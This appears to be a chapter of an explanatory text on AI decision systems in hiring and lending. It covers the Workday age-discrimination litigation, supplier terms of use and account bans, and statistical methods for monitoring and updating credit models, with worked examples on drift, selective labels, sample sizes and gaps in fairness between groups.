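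In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. The group consists of people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers can switch the AI features off and that the effects would vary between employers. Lin thought the applicants still shared the main question of whether the system disadvantages older people. The two sides still had to settle what counts as a recommendation. One feature rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as strong, good, fair or low, and it was unclear whether a "good" rating counted as one.

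Evidence has been harder to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 ruling that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected them for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. The court found that Workday had not waived the privilege by saying publicly that it tested for bias. The applicants also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data, but the court found that Workday had no legal right to obtain these data on demand. Some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday. A buyer can avoid part of this problem by running its own tests and keeping its own records.

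In June 2026 Lin ruled that Californian discrimination law could apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs were in other states, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters in California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law an agent is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too. Workday told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal a ruling on the age claims early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

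The applicants asked in September to bring the case as a class action. Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one, Workday opposes the class action and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In the other, it asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

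Workday also points out that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most applicants would meet rejection or silence from both kinds of employer even if the AI had reduced some people's chances. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications, according to the applicants' filing as reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). A better test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, but this requires the missing age data.

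Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The hearing will decide only whether applicants can sue over the software together, not whether it discriminates. If they can't, each would have to pursue a claim alone, often without knowing whether the AI had scored them. Holding Workday liable would not clear its customers. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) warns that employers remain liable for their vendors' mistakes.

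### When suppliers hold users responsible

Suppliers also hold users responsible, mostly through terms of use and the threat of closing their accounts. This is often fair, since it is reasonable to blame a person who knew the rule, understood what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Someone who asks a chatbot to design a fake payslip for a loan application knows what it is for, while the supplier may see only a request for a document template. Closing the account may also protect other lenders.

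Terms of use are unfair when they give people duties they cannot carry out. OpenAI's 2024 terms told users to evaluate the accuracy of ChatGPT's output. This is reasonable for a programmer who can run the code, but many people ask a legal or medical question because they can't judge the answer themselves. Operators can do the same to their staff. A lender might require loan officers to verify every score, but show them no reasons for the scores and give them 60 applications a day, which leaves eight minutes for each. The rule would prevent few mistakes and would mainly determine who gets blamed.

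Suppliers can also use their terms as a legal defence. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company denied causing his death and said he had broken its terms, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from bypassing its safeguards. These rules may be sensible, but a supplier has much more control than a teenager over how its product responds to someone in distress.

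A supplier that uses an ML system to detect abuse and ban accounts is also making decisions about people. It becomes the operator of that system, and its users become the affected people. If a service has a million users and 1,000 of them seriously break the rules, a detector that catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 900 offenders and 4,995 innocent people. If the supplier banned everyone flagged, about 85% of the bans would be mistakes. The detector might also make more mistakes about some groups, such as people who describe abuse they have suffered.

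A ban harms some users far more than others. A casual user can switch to another chatbot, but a small firm may lose its customer records and a tool it needs every day. Closing a firm's whole account because one employee broke the rules also punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong. Separate logins for each employee let the supplier suspend only the person responsible. For each ban, the supplier should record the rule, the messages that broke it, the detector's version and the staff member who confirmed the decision.

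## Monitoring performance and fairness after release

Monitoring means collecting data from a running system to check that it still works as well as it did in testing. Even if the lender's credit model met every release condition, a new file format at the credit bureau or a rise in interest rates can make its decisions worse without triggering an error message.

### The parts of a monitor

In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: defining what to check, collecting the data, detecting problems, notifying someone, analysing the cause and responding. The lender might make these choices for the first four stages.

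| Part | The lender's choice |
|---|---|
| Log | each application's inputs, score, decision and software versions, with group membership stored separately |
| Baseline | the first three months after full release, later extended to a year |
| Measures for each group | approval rate, cases referred to staff, empty fields, early missed payments |
| Test | whether a change is too large to be chance |
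| Alarm | a message if a change passes the test and is at least 3 points |
| Recipient | the risk analyst who validates the system, or the duty manager if the fault is urgent |

Storing group membership separately keeps it away from the loan officers who make decisions. If the lender estimates membership from names and addresses, it should use the same method throughout, because a new method may change the measured gap between groups even if the lender's decisions have not changed.

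Comparing each month with a fixed baseline is better than comparing it with the previous month. If group B's approval rate fell by half a percentage point every month, each monthly comparison would show little change, but after a year the rate would be six points lower. The baseline should eventually cover a full year because applicants in December may differ from those in June.

The alarm needs a minimum size of change because, with enough data, even trivial changes are statistically significant. The lender receives about 38,000 applications a year from group A, so a one-percentage-point change in the group's approval rate from one year to the next would be statistically significant, although it might not matter to anyone.

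Some faults are much easier to detect than others. When the missed-payments field arrived empty in the earlier example, the approval rate rose from 71% to 83%. A test on the approval rate would probably detect this within a day, after about 130 applications. An alarm that triggers when more than 10% of the fields are empty would detect it sooner.

The alarm message should include the figures, the number of applicants behind them and any recent changes to the software or data, because finding the cause is usually the slow part. Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detection and alerting, while people still do much of the analysis by hand. The most frequently mentioned challenge in their sources is tracing a fault to the part of the system where it began.

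### Two kinds of drift

Input drift is a change in who applies or in the data recorded about them. Suppose a lender advertises at universities and gets more applicants with short credit histories. Its approval rate may fall, but if people with a given score repay as often as before, the scores are still accurate.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. If a large local employer announces that it will close, next month's applicants may have the same incomes and debts as last month's, but fewer will repay. Concept drift makes the scores themselves wrong, and it is harder to detect because the lender has to wait to see who repays. Naveed and colleagues found monitoring for it in only two of the 94 sources they reviewed.

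Credit analysts often measure drift in the inputs with the population stability index (PSI). They sort applicants into bands and compare each band's current share of applicants, c, with its share in the baseline, b:

PSI = the sum over all bands of (c − b) × ln(c ÷ b)

The index is zero if no share has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. Suppose group A makes up 80% of applicants, and debts rise sharply among applicants in group B but not in group A.

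| Debt compared with income | Baseline in both groups | Group B now | Group B's PSI | All applicants now | Overall PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% | 0.275 | 44% | 0.008 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 50% | 0.275 | 26% | 0.016 |
| Total | | | 0.55 | | 0.02 |

A lender that calculated only the overall index would conclude that nothing had changed, even though group B's index is more than twice the level that counts as a large change. But the index is unreliable for small groups. With ten bands and only 100 applicants, it would average about 0.1 by chance.

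Analysts can also calculate the index for the model's scores, which the lender has immediately. Naveed and colleagues warn that a change in predictions does not by itself show that a model has got worse. For example, group B's approval rate would fall from 50.4% to 45.4% if the share of its applicants who would repay fell from 60% to just under 54% and the model's error rates stayed the same. A fault that affects only group B could cause the same drop.

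To narrow down the cause, the analyst can rerun a fixed set of old applications, as in the earlier check for unannounced changes by a supplier. If the decisions stay the same, the applicants or their incoming records have probably changed, and the analyst should check the records next. Only repayment data can show whether the extra refusals were right.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The recorded outcomes that a lender needs to check its predictions, which engineers call labels, arrive at very different times.

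| Information | When the lender has it |
|---|---|
| Approvals and refusals | at once |
| Early missed payments | after one to three months |
| Defaults, defined over two years of payments | after two years |
| Whether refused applicants would have repaid | never, in the ordinary course of business |

Early missed payments are an imperfect guide to defaults, since some people who miss one payment catch up and others start missing payments much later.

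The selective labels problem in the last row matters most for fairness. The lender's main release condition limits the gap in true positive rates, and calculating these rates requires knowing how many creditworthy people the lender refused.

Suppose the true positive rate in group B falls from 82% to 76%. Among 2,000 applicants from the group, the lender now refuses 72 more who would have repaid. The share of approved borrowers who repay barely changes, from 97.6% to 97.4%, so the loan book would look as healthy as before.

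The lender can get the missing figure by extending the earlier experiment to everyone it refuses, instead of approving only a few applicants just below the cut-off. In the original test, it refused 992 applicants in group B. Of these, 128 scored between 70% and 80%, and 96 of them would repay. Of the other 864, 120 would repay. The lender could, for example, approve one in four of the 128 and one in 24 of the 864.

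| Score of refused applicants | Approved at random | Repay | Each one represents | Estimated creditworthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | 32 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Below 70% | 36 | 5 | 24 | 120 |
| Total | 68 | 29 | | 216 |

The lender already knows that 984 approved borrowers repaid, so its estimate of the true positive rate is 984 ÷ (984 + 216), or 82%. This estimate depends heavily on the five people in the second row, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 89%. The experiment also produces 39 defaults, leaving those borrowers with debts they cannot pay. With the earlier costs of four units for a default and one for a missed good loan, the lender loses a net 127 units. Smaller loans would reduce the harm to both the lender and the borrowers who default.

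Credit bureau records are a cheaper source, because they show whether refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere, but applicants who found another lender may be better risks than those who did not. The lender can also estimate the rate from its own scores. If the 992 refused applicants have an average score of 21.8%, about 216 would have repaid. This works only while the scores are accurate, so it fails under concept drift, when the lender most needs the estimate. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of such substitutes for labels as an open problem.

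An operator's own actions can also prevent it from collecting labels. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was fraud, so it cannot easily count how often it blocks honest customers' payments.

### How many applicants a test needs

Suppose the lender wants to detect a fall in group B's approval rate from 50.4% to 45.4%. It compares two periods and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, which is the significance level. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call the power of the test. The number of group B applicants it needs in each period is approximately

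n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.498 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560. Group B makes up a fifth of applicants, so each period must contain about 7,800 applications in all. At 4,000 applications a month, that takes about two months.

If the lender already knows the old rate almost exactly from several years of records, it can detect the change sooner, with only about 780 new applicants from group B, or one month's worth. Smaller changes take far longer to detect, because halving the size of the change quadruples the number of applicants needed. Detecting a two-point fall would require about 9,800 group B applicants in each period, roughly a year of applications.

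If the lender tested every week instead, each test would cover about 200 applicants from group B. Even with a very long baseline, a single test would detect a real five-point fall less than a third of the time. If nothing changed all year, 52 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of producing at least one false alarm. A lender that tracked 20 measures this way would get about one false alarm a week, and its analyst would probably start ignoring the alarms.

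The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each weekly test would then use a significance level of about 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on one measure to 5% a year. But each test would need more than twice as many applicants to have the same power.

### Checking after every decision

Sequential methods account for repeated checks of the data from the start. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that estimate a fairness measure, with a margin of error, after every observation. They distinguish two guarantees. At a 95% confidence level, a "pointwise sound" monitor has at least a 95% chance of being right at any one time, while a "uniformly sound" monitor has at least that chance of being right throughout its run, however long that is.

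A lender that checks its dashboard every day and acts on the worst figure needs the uniform guarantee. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a pointwise monitor that runs forever will almost surely be wrong at least once.

For a simple share, such as the proportion of observations of one kind, Henzinger and colleagues' general method gives these margins after t observations:

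- pointwise: √(9τ × ln(2/δ) ÷ 2t)
- uniform: √(9τ × ln(π²t²/3δ) ÷ 2t)

δ is the permitted chance of error, and τ is an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the process's starting point stops affecting its current state. With δ at 5%, τ at 1 and 10,000 observations, the pointwise margin is 4.1 points and the uniform margin is 10.1 points. A gap between two groups combines several shares, so its margin is wider. Henzinger and colleagues get narrower margins when the monitor can observe the full state of the process.

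Each update took less than a millisecond in the lending and college admission examples, so speed is not a problem. The general method's assumptions are harder to meet, since it requires a decision rule that never changes, a process that has already settled into its long-run pattern, and a known limit on the mixing time.

A lender mostly wants to know whether something has changed, and a running average shows changes slowly. Suppose group B's approval rate is 50.4% over the 9,600 applicants in the first year after release, then drops to 40.4% over the next 800. The average since release falls only to 49.6%. The lender could restart the monitor whenever it changes the model, but it would still need to compare recent months with the baseline.

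Cano and colleagues show that a monitor cannot predict long-run fairness without some assumption about how the process it monitors may change. For example, a lender that has refused everyone so far could start approving everyone tomorrow, and no record of past refusals could rule that out.

Another sequential approach is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a test for an auditor who can submit cases to a model but not see inside it. The test checks whether the gap between two groups is above a tolerance of 5 points. After each case, the auditor compares the best-fitting explanation with a gap above 5 points to the best-fitting explanation with a smaller gap. If the first fits the results at least 16 times better, the auditor declares a violation. If the second fits about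 five times better, the model passes. Otherwise the auditor submits another case, up to a limit of 4,000.

To compare men with women, they ran the test 20 times on each of several models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The table shows the results for the more stable of their two basic models, when the auditor could see only its yes-or-no predictions.

| Measure and dataset | True gap | Average cases used | Correct | Inconclusive |
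|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, Adult dataset | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Selection rate, California survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| True positive rate, California survey | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| True positive rate, Adult dataset | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The method saves a great deal of work when the gap is far above the tolerance, but is often inconclusive when the gap is close to it. The lender's gap in true positive rates, 8 points against a limit of 5, would be difficult to test this way. A conventional test that used all 3,362 available cases was correct every time on the 7.5-point gap.

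Wrong answers were rare, but the test found a violation in 2 of 20 runs on the less stable model, whose true gap in true positive rates on the California data was only 0.9 points. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim an exact error rate for their stopping rule. Their test also assumes that the model doesn't change. To compare true positive rates, it requires cases with known outcomes, which the lender mostly lacks for people it refused.

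Giving the auditor access to the model's raw scores sometimes helped. With them, an audit of the 9.2-point gap needed an average of 708 cases instead of 2,349. However, that version tests for a gap in average scores, which may differ from the gap in decisions. The raw scores also made some audits of true positive rates less conclusive.

### Monitoring a chat assistant

The lender can't use repayment records to check its chat assistant's answers. If a customer asks how to reduce a monthly payment, nobody may ever record whether the advice was right. Operators mostly rely on three substitutes for labels.

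| Method | Main source of error | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| People grade a sample of conversations | they read too few to find rare faults, and may disagree | staff read what customers wrote |
| Another model grades the conversations | it makes its own mistakes, perhaps more about some groups | a second system, possibly another company's, processes every message |
| Software sorts conversations by topic and reports totals | totals cannot show whether an answer was right | lower, but details of a rare topic may identify someone |

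Human grading is slow and expensive. If 1% of answers contain a serious mistake and staff grade 200 conversations, they have a 13% chance of seeing no mistakes. Finding a difference between groups takes many more conversations, and the lender may not know which group a customer belongs to.

Model graders can check every conversation, but if they make more errors on one group's conversations, they can report a gap in quality that doesn't exist. Suppose the assistant gives a bad answer 2% of the time to everyone. The grader catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, so it flags 6.5% of conversations. If it wrongly flags 10% of good answers to customers who write in African American English, it flags 11.4% of their conversations. The lender would see a gap of almost five percentage points between two groups who received equally good answers.

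To correct for this, people should grade a random sample of conversations in each group, including some that the model did not flag. If the model flags 80% of the bad answers in the sample and 5% of the good ones, the lender can calculate the true rate of bad answers from the 6.5% flagged, as (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2%. Human graders also make mistakes, but the lender needs their grades to measure the model's errors.

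Counts of conversations by topic can reveal new uses, such as customers asking the assistant about divorce instead of loans. Rao and colleagues discuss Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models. Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot establish for certain what a user intended, and that patterns in one company's conversations may not hold for another's. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. For example, reporting that one customer asked about a payment missed after a particular accident might identify that customer, whereas reporting that 400 customers asked about missed payments identifies nobody.

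If the assistant can also act, for example by moving a payment date, the lender needs to log each step it takes. Naveed and colleagues note that an assistant can take unsafe or unnecessary actions and still give a correct final answer.

### What organisations do in practice

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with ML systems, 77% of whom said they monitored systems in use. Of all participants, 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored manually and 9% relied on user feedback.

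About 40% of participants said finding and fixing a problem took anywhere from three days to more than a week. In a week, the lender would decide more than 900 applications. Participants also complained about false alarms and said alert thresholds were hard to choose, which is understandable given the arithmetic above.

Only a small share of participants monitored fairness. One said the reason was a lack of balanced data on true outcomes across subgroups. Many said they cared about fairness, and fairness monitoring was among the most popular choices when participants were asked what tools should do better.

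About three-quarters of the people who monitored their systems had encountered problems after release, compared with roughly half of those who didn't monitor. People who don't monitor may miss problems, and people who have had problems may be more likely to start monitoring.

The survey is a poor guide to how common monitoring is worldwide. The researchers recruited through social media, direct messages and a paid survey site, and 78% of participants lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. The 77% also can't be compared directly with the 58% of American hospitals that said they monitored most or all of their predictive models.

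An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues found that organisations did not monitor most of their models in use, and that those who did monitor mainly watched inputs and outputs. That finding concerns the share of models, while the 77% is a share of people, so the two surveys are not evidence of rapid progress. Someone who monitors one model out of five could truthfully answer yes in the later survey.

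There is also little evidence that the available tools work. Of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The reviewers found no formal evaluation for 45 of these. Another 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. Many of the sources are vendors' websites. One vendor, Sentry, reports 20% to 30% faster incident resolution without publishing a formal evaluation.

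Even the formal evaluations mostly measure detection and speed, and rarely measure whether monitoring improved results for an organisation or the people it serves. None of the 94 sources covers a whole system, from the incoming data to the effects of its decisions. A lender could buy a well-tested drift detector and still miss a fault in the letters it sends to applicants.

Seventeen sources in the review offer ways to monitor fairness, safety or similar properties, while only four mention gaps in this area as a challenge. Together with the 2025 survey, this suggests that many teams could measure fairness with existing tools but lack the data, the time or an instruction to do so.

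### NIST's categories and the gaps it found

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which the lender could apply as follows.

| Category | A question for the lender |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the model still predict repayment? |
| Operational | Do decisions still arrive on time when many people apply? |
| Human factors | Do loan officers understand the scores? |
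| Security | Can someone manipulate the inputs to get a loan? |
| Compliance | Does the lender still meet its legal duties? |
| Large-scale impacts | Is the system changing who in the region can get credit? |

Fairness has no category of its own. A workshop question about whether some groups are harmed more than others appears under large-scale impacts, but unequal error rates could also count as a functional failure or a breach of the law. An operator that assigns each category to a different team should therefore name one team to track gaps between groups, or each team may assume another is doing it.

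The most general gap Rao and colleagues identify is the lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. They also describe missing data on true outcomes, logs scattered across systems, and too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time. Suppliers and operators share little information, partly because companies have few incentives to disclose problems. For example, a supplier may not know how its model performs at a lender, and the lender may not know that the model has failed elsewhere.

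Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to do after finding an anomaly, and asked how often they should monitor. How often the lender should check depends on how quickly each kind of evidence builds up. It can check for empty fields every hour and overall approval rates every day, but it should wait about two months between formal tests for a five-point change in group B. It can review defaults once a year, as each year's loans reach the end of their two-year period.

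## Updating a model without widening gaps between groups

When monitoring shows that a model has got worse, the operator has to choose how to fix it. Most updates aim to restore average performance, but an update that does this can still leave one group worse off.

### Choosing a repair

A drop in performance does not always mean that a model needs repair. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136. The hospital had begun using the model on a much broader set of patients, and among the original patients the number was only 22. The hospital had to decide whether the wider use was worthwhile,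 which is separate from whether the model had decayed.

Faulty data also need a fix outside the model. If the lender retrained while its code still read empty missed-payments fields as zero, the new model would learn from data containing the same error.

| Response | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | nothing, but it adds no new faults | a real change in who repays |
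| Correct the intercept | scores that are too high or too low for everyone | errors that differ between groups |
| Recalibrate | scores that are also too extreme or too cautious | a wrong ranking of applicants |
| Retrain | changed relations between the inputs and repayment | missing or biased outcomes |
| Return to an earlier version | a fault that the latest update introduced | changes in the outside world |

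The two middle options between leaving the model alone and retraining it adjust the scores without touching the model itself. In their simplest form, both use

log-odds(new score) = a + b × log-odds(old score)

The odds are the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting, so a score of 80% means odds of 4. An intercept correction keeps the slope b at 1 and changes only the intercept a, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Recalibration also changes b, which spreads the scores out or pulls them together. Both methods keep applicants in the same order as long as b is positive.

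A common approach is to try these simple corrections first and retrain only if they fail. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends this for kidney disease models. Davis and colleagues caution that retraining on recent cases discards what the old model had learned, can fit the new model to chance patterns, and may do no better than recalibration. These risks are greatest for small organisations because they have the fewest cases. An operator that bought its model may be unable to do either, since some licences forbid local recalibration as well as retraining.

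A correction fitted to everyone can harm a group whose scores were right. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 80%, and a recession affects only group A. Among applicants who score 85%, only 80% now repay in group A, but 85% still do in group B. If group A makes up four-fifths of these applicants, 81% repay overall, so an intercept correction lowers a score of 85% to 81%. The same correction lowers a score of 84% to just under 80%, so the lender would start refusing people in group B who used to score between 80% and 84%, even though they are as likely to repay as before.

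Separate corrections for each group would avoid this, but they conflict with the same US law that separate cut-offs do. The lender could instead retrain the model with an input that explains the change, such as the applicant's industry.

### Ten years of updates at veterans' hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used 1,739,666 surgical cases at US veterans' hospitals to test the effect of updating models. They trained three models on 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Race was not an input. They then ran a fixed version and an updated version of each model on the cases from 2014 to 2023 and compared groups every quarter.

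A drift detector triggered an update when the model's overall calibration got worse. A statistical procedure then selected whether to keep the model, correct its intercept, or apply one of two kinds of recalibration. Retraining was not an option, and neither the detector nor the procedure used race or sex.

Accuracy and calibration declined over time in all three original models. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. It had been 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients in the 2013 test, but apparently became less accurate for them than for White patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. In the readmission model, the racial gaps stayed fairly stable with or without updates.

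The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in every original model, but updating had a different effect on each.

| Outcome | Number of updates | Effect on the accuracy gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | the gap still widened, but by less |
| Readmission | 6 | the gap returned to nearly its initial size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | little or none |

The models were more accurate for women than for men from the start, by 9 to 12.5 points. But the readmission model detected a smaller share of readmissions among women, by about 14 points, and the pneumonia model had a similar gap of about 18 points. Women had fewer complications, so a model could be right about most women by predicting no complications.

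Different measures could also move in opposite directions. As the original pneumonia model aged, its accuracy gap between the sexes widened while its calibration gap narrowed. The calibration gap narrowed only because predictions got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating the model then improved calibration more for men, which left a larger gap than in the model without the update. A hospital that judged the update by this gap alone would have rejected it, even though it mostly helped.

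Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy and calibration, but it then caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start. This is probably because readmissions had become rarer, so recalibration lowered the scores and fewer patients reached the threshold. Operators should therefore recheck the threshold after recalibrating.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. Only 9% of the cases involved women, and other racial groups were too small for quarterly comparisons, so the racial results cover only Black and White patients. They tested many trends without formally correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. They measured the models' performance but not its effects on patients.

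Retraining might have done better but would not necessarily have closed the gaps. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* found that retraining a model of prolonged opioid use improved its overall performance but left disparities for high-risk groups, including patients who had taken opioids before.

### How retraining can shut people out

When a lender retrains its model only on the people it approved, its past decisions determine the training data. Suppose groups A and B each contain many kinds of applicant, such as market traders or recent graduates, and 85% of every kind would repay. Between updates, the lender makes 200 loans to each kind of applicant in group A and 20 to each kind in group B, which is smaller.

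1. The lender waits for the outcomes and retrains on the latest loans alone.
2. By chance, fewer than 80% of borrowers repay in about 2% of the kinds with 200 loans and 17% of the kinds with 20 loans.
3. The new model scores these kinds below the cut-off of 80%, and the lender refuses them.
4. They get no loans, so the next update contains no evidence that the model was wrong. The remaining kinds run the same risk again.

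| Updates | Kinds wrongly shut out in group A | Kinds wrongly shut out in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 31% |
| 5 | 11% | 61% |

Both groups repay equally well throughout. A real model would share information between similar applicants, and keeping older loans in the training data would slow the process, but neither would supply the missing outcomes.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that this loop disappears if cases enter the training data regardless of the decision. The lender can get closer to that by retraining on the applicants it would have refused but approved at random for monitoring, with the same weights.

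Measuring fairness only on approved borrowers hides any gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share approved among applicants who would repay. When only approved borrowers are counted, that rate is 100% in both groups and the measured gap is always zero, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*.

Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can distort the gap too. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in each group's estimated repayment rate equals the share refused times the average prediction error among those refused. The lender refuses 24% of group A and 49.6% of group B. If its predictions for refused applicants are 5 points too low in both groups, it underestimates repayment by 1.2 points in group A and 2.5 in group B, which makes group B look worse by comparison.

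Hospitals face another version of this problem when a model works well. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the record shows a high-risk patient with no complication. A model retrained on such records may learn that these patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

### Long-run effects of fairness rules

A model can change the people it scores even if it is never updated. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. A lender may also charge a borrower it considers risky more interest, which makes default more likely.

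Because of such effects, a rule that looks fair today can hurt the people it is meant to help, for example by giving them loans they cannot repay. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a fairer policy has the opposite effect and is also better for the lender. They simulated 500,000 applicants using credit scores and repayment rates for Black and White Americans. In their main example, repayment raised a score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and refusal lowered it by 50. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned.

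With those costs, the lender breaks even on an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying, but a loan raises the applicant's score on average if that chance is above 67%. Lending to someone just below 83% therefore costs the lender almost nothing now, and borrowers who repay come back as better customers.

The lender's results depended on which fairness rule it used. One rule reduced the refusal rate of the worse-off group without lowering any other group's approval rate. Giving this rule some weight reduced both the lender's later losses and refusals of Black applicants. Another rule equalised refusal rates, partly by refusing more White applicants. Because White applicants were the large majority, the lender did best by giving that rule no weight.

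The simulation also showed that a lender tracking only accuracy could mistake harm to borrowers for progress. When scores could only fall, and only after a default, lending to more people who were likely to default made the lender's later decisions more accurate, because the defaults lowered these borrowers' scores and the lender then correctly refused them.

These results cover a single round of lending, with score changes that the researchers chose and a separate cut-off for each group. They still give the lender a reason to track how borrowers fare after the loan instead of judging a model update only by the first lending decisions it produces.

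### A release test for updates

The lender should compare the old and new versions on the same recent applications, none of which it used for training or choosing the update. Suppose it gets these results for applicants who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 6,400 | 1,200 |
| Old version approves | 5,760 (90%) | 984 (82%) |
| Approved by the old version only | 400 | 60 |
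| Approved by the new version only | 80 | 36 |
| New version approves | 5,440 (85%) | 960 (80%) |

The new version narrows the gap from 8 points to 5, which meets the lender's original limit, but it does so by refusing more creditworthy people in both groups. Ceross and Zhu (2026) report a real example in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. Updating employment-prediction models narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people rose by almost 0.6 points. When they weighted the same records by the number of people each represented, the gap widened.

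Testing both versions on the same applications makes the comparison more precise, because cases on which the versions agree cancel out. Group B's 2-point fall has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, compared with about 3.1 if the lender had tested each version on a separate sample of 1,200.

Changes in the gap are harder to measure. Random error can make two equal rates look different, but a measured gap can never be below zero, so small gaps tend to look too large. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the old model has no gap and the update creates one of 5 points, but an audit would on average show an increase of only about 3. They also simulated 2,000 audits, each with 1,250 cases in each of ten periods. One standard statistical method gave a correct conclusion in 78 audits, a wrong one in 3 and none in the rest. Another standard method gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones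 on the same data. Thirteen of those wrong conclusions were that updating had narrowed the gap by more than half a point.

It is therefore safer to set a limit on harm to each group as well as on the gap. The lender might release an update only if

- the true positive rate in each group falls by less than 2 points from the current version, even at the worst end of the margin of error
- the new version passes the same test against the original version, so that small losses cannot add up over several updates
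- it meets all the original release conditions
- staff have practised switching back to the old version.

The new version in the table fails the first condition in both groups. If a group is too small for the test, someone can read every case where the two versions give different outputs.

The lender also needs outcomes for people whom the old version refused. Without them, it would see the 60 good customers in group B whom the new version rejects but not the 36 whom the new version adds, and would wrongly conclude that almost any change was harmful. It can estimate these outcomes from the applicants it approved at random.

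The lender can switch back only if it has kept the old model, its input code and its cut-off. It can release the new version to a small share of applicants first, while the old one scores the same applications without affecting decisions. If the new version breaches a limit, the lender then knows what decisions the old one would have produced. An emergency withdrawal would depend on the same preparation.

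### Agreeing changes with a regulator in advance

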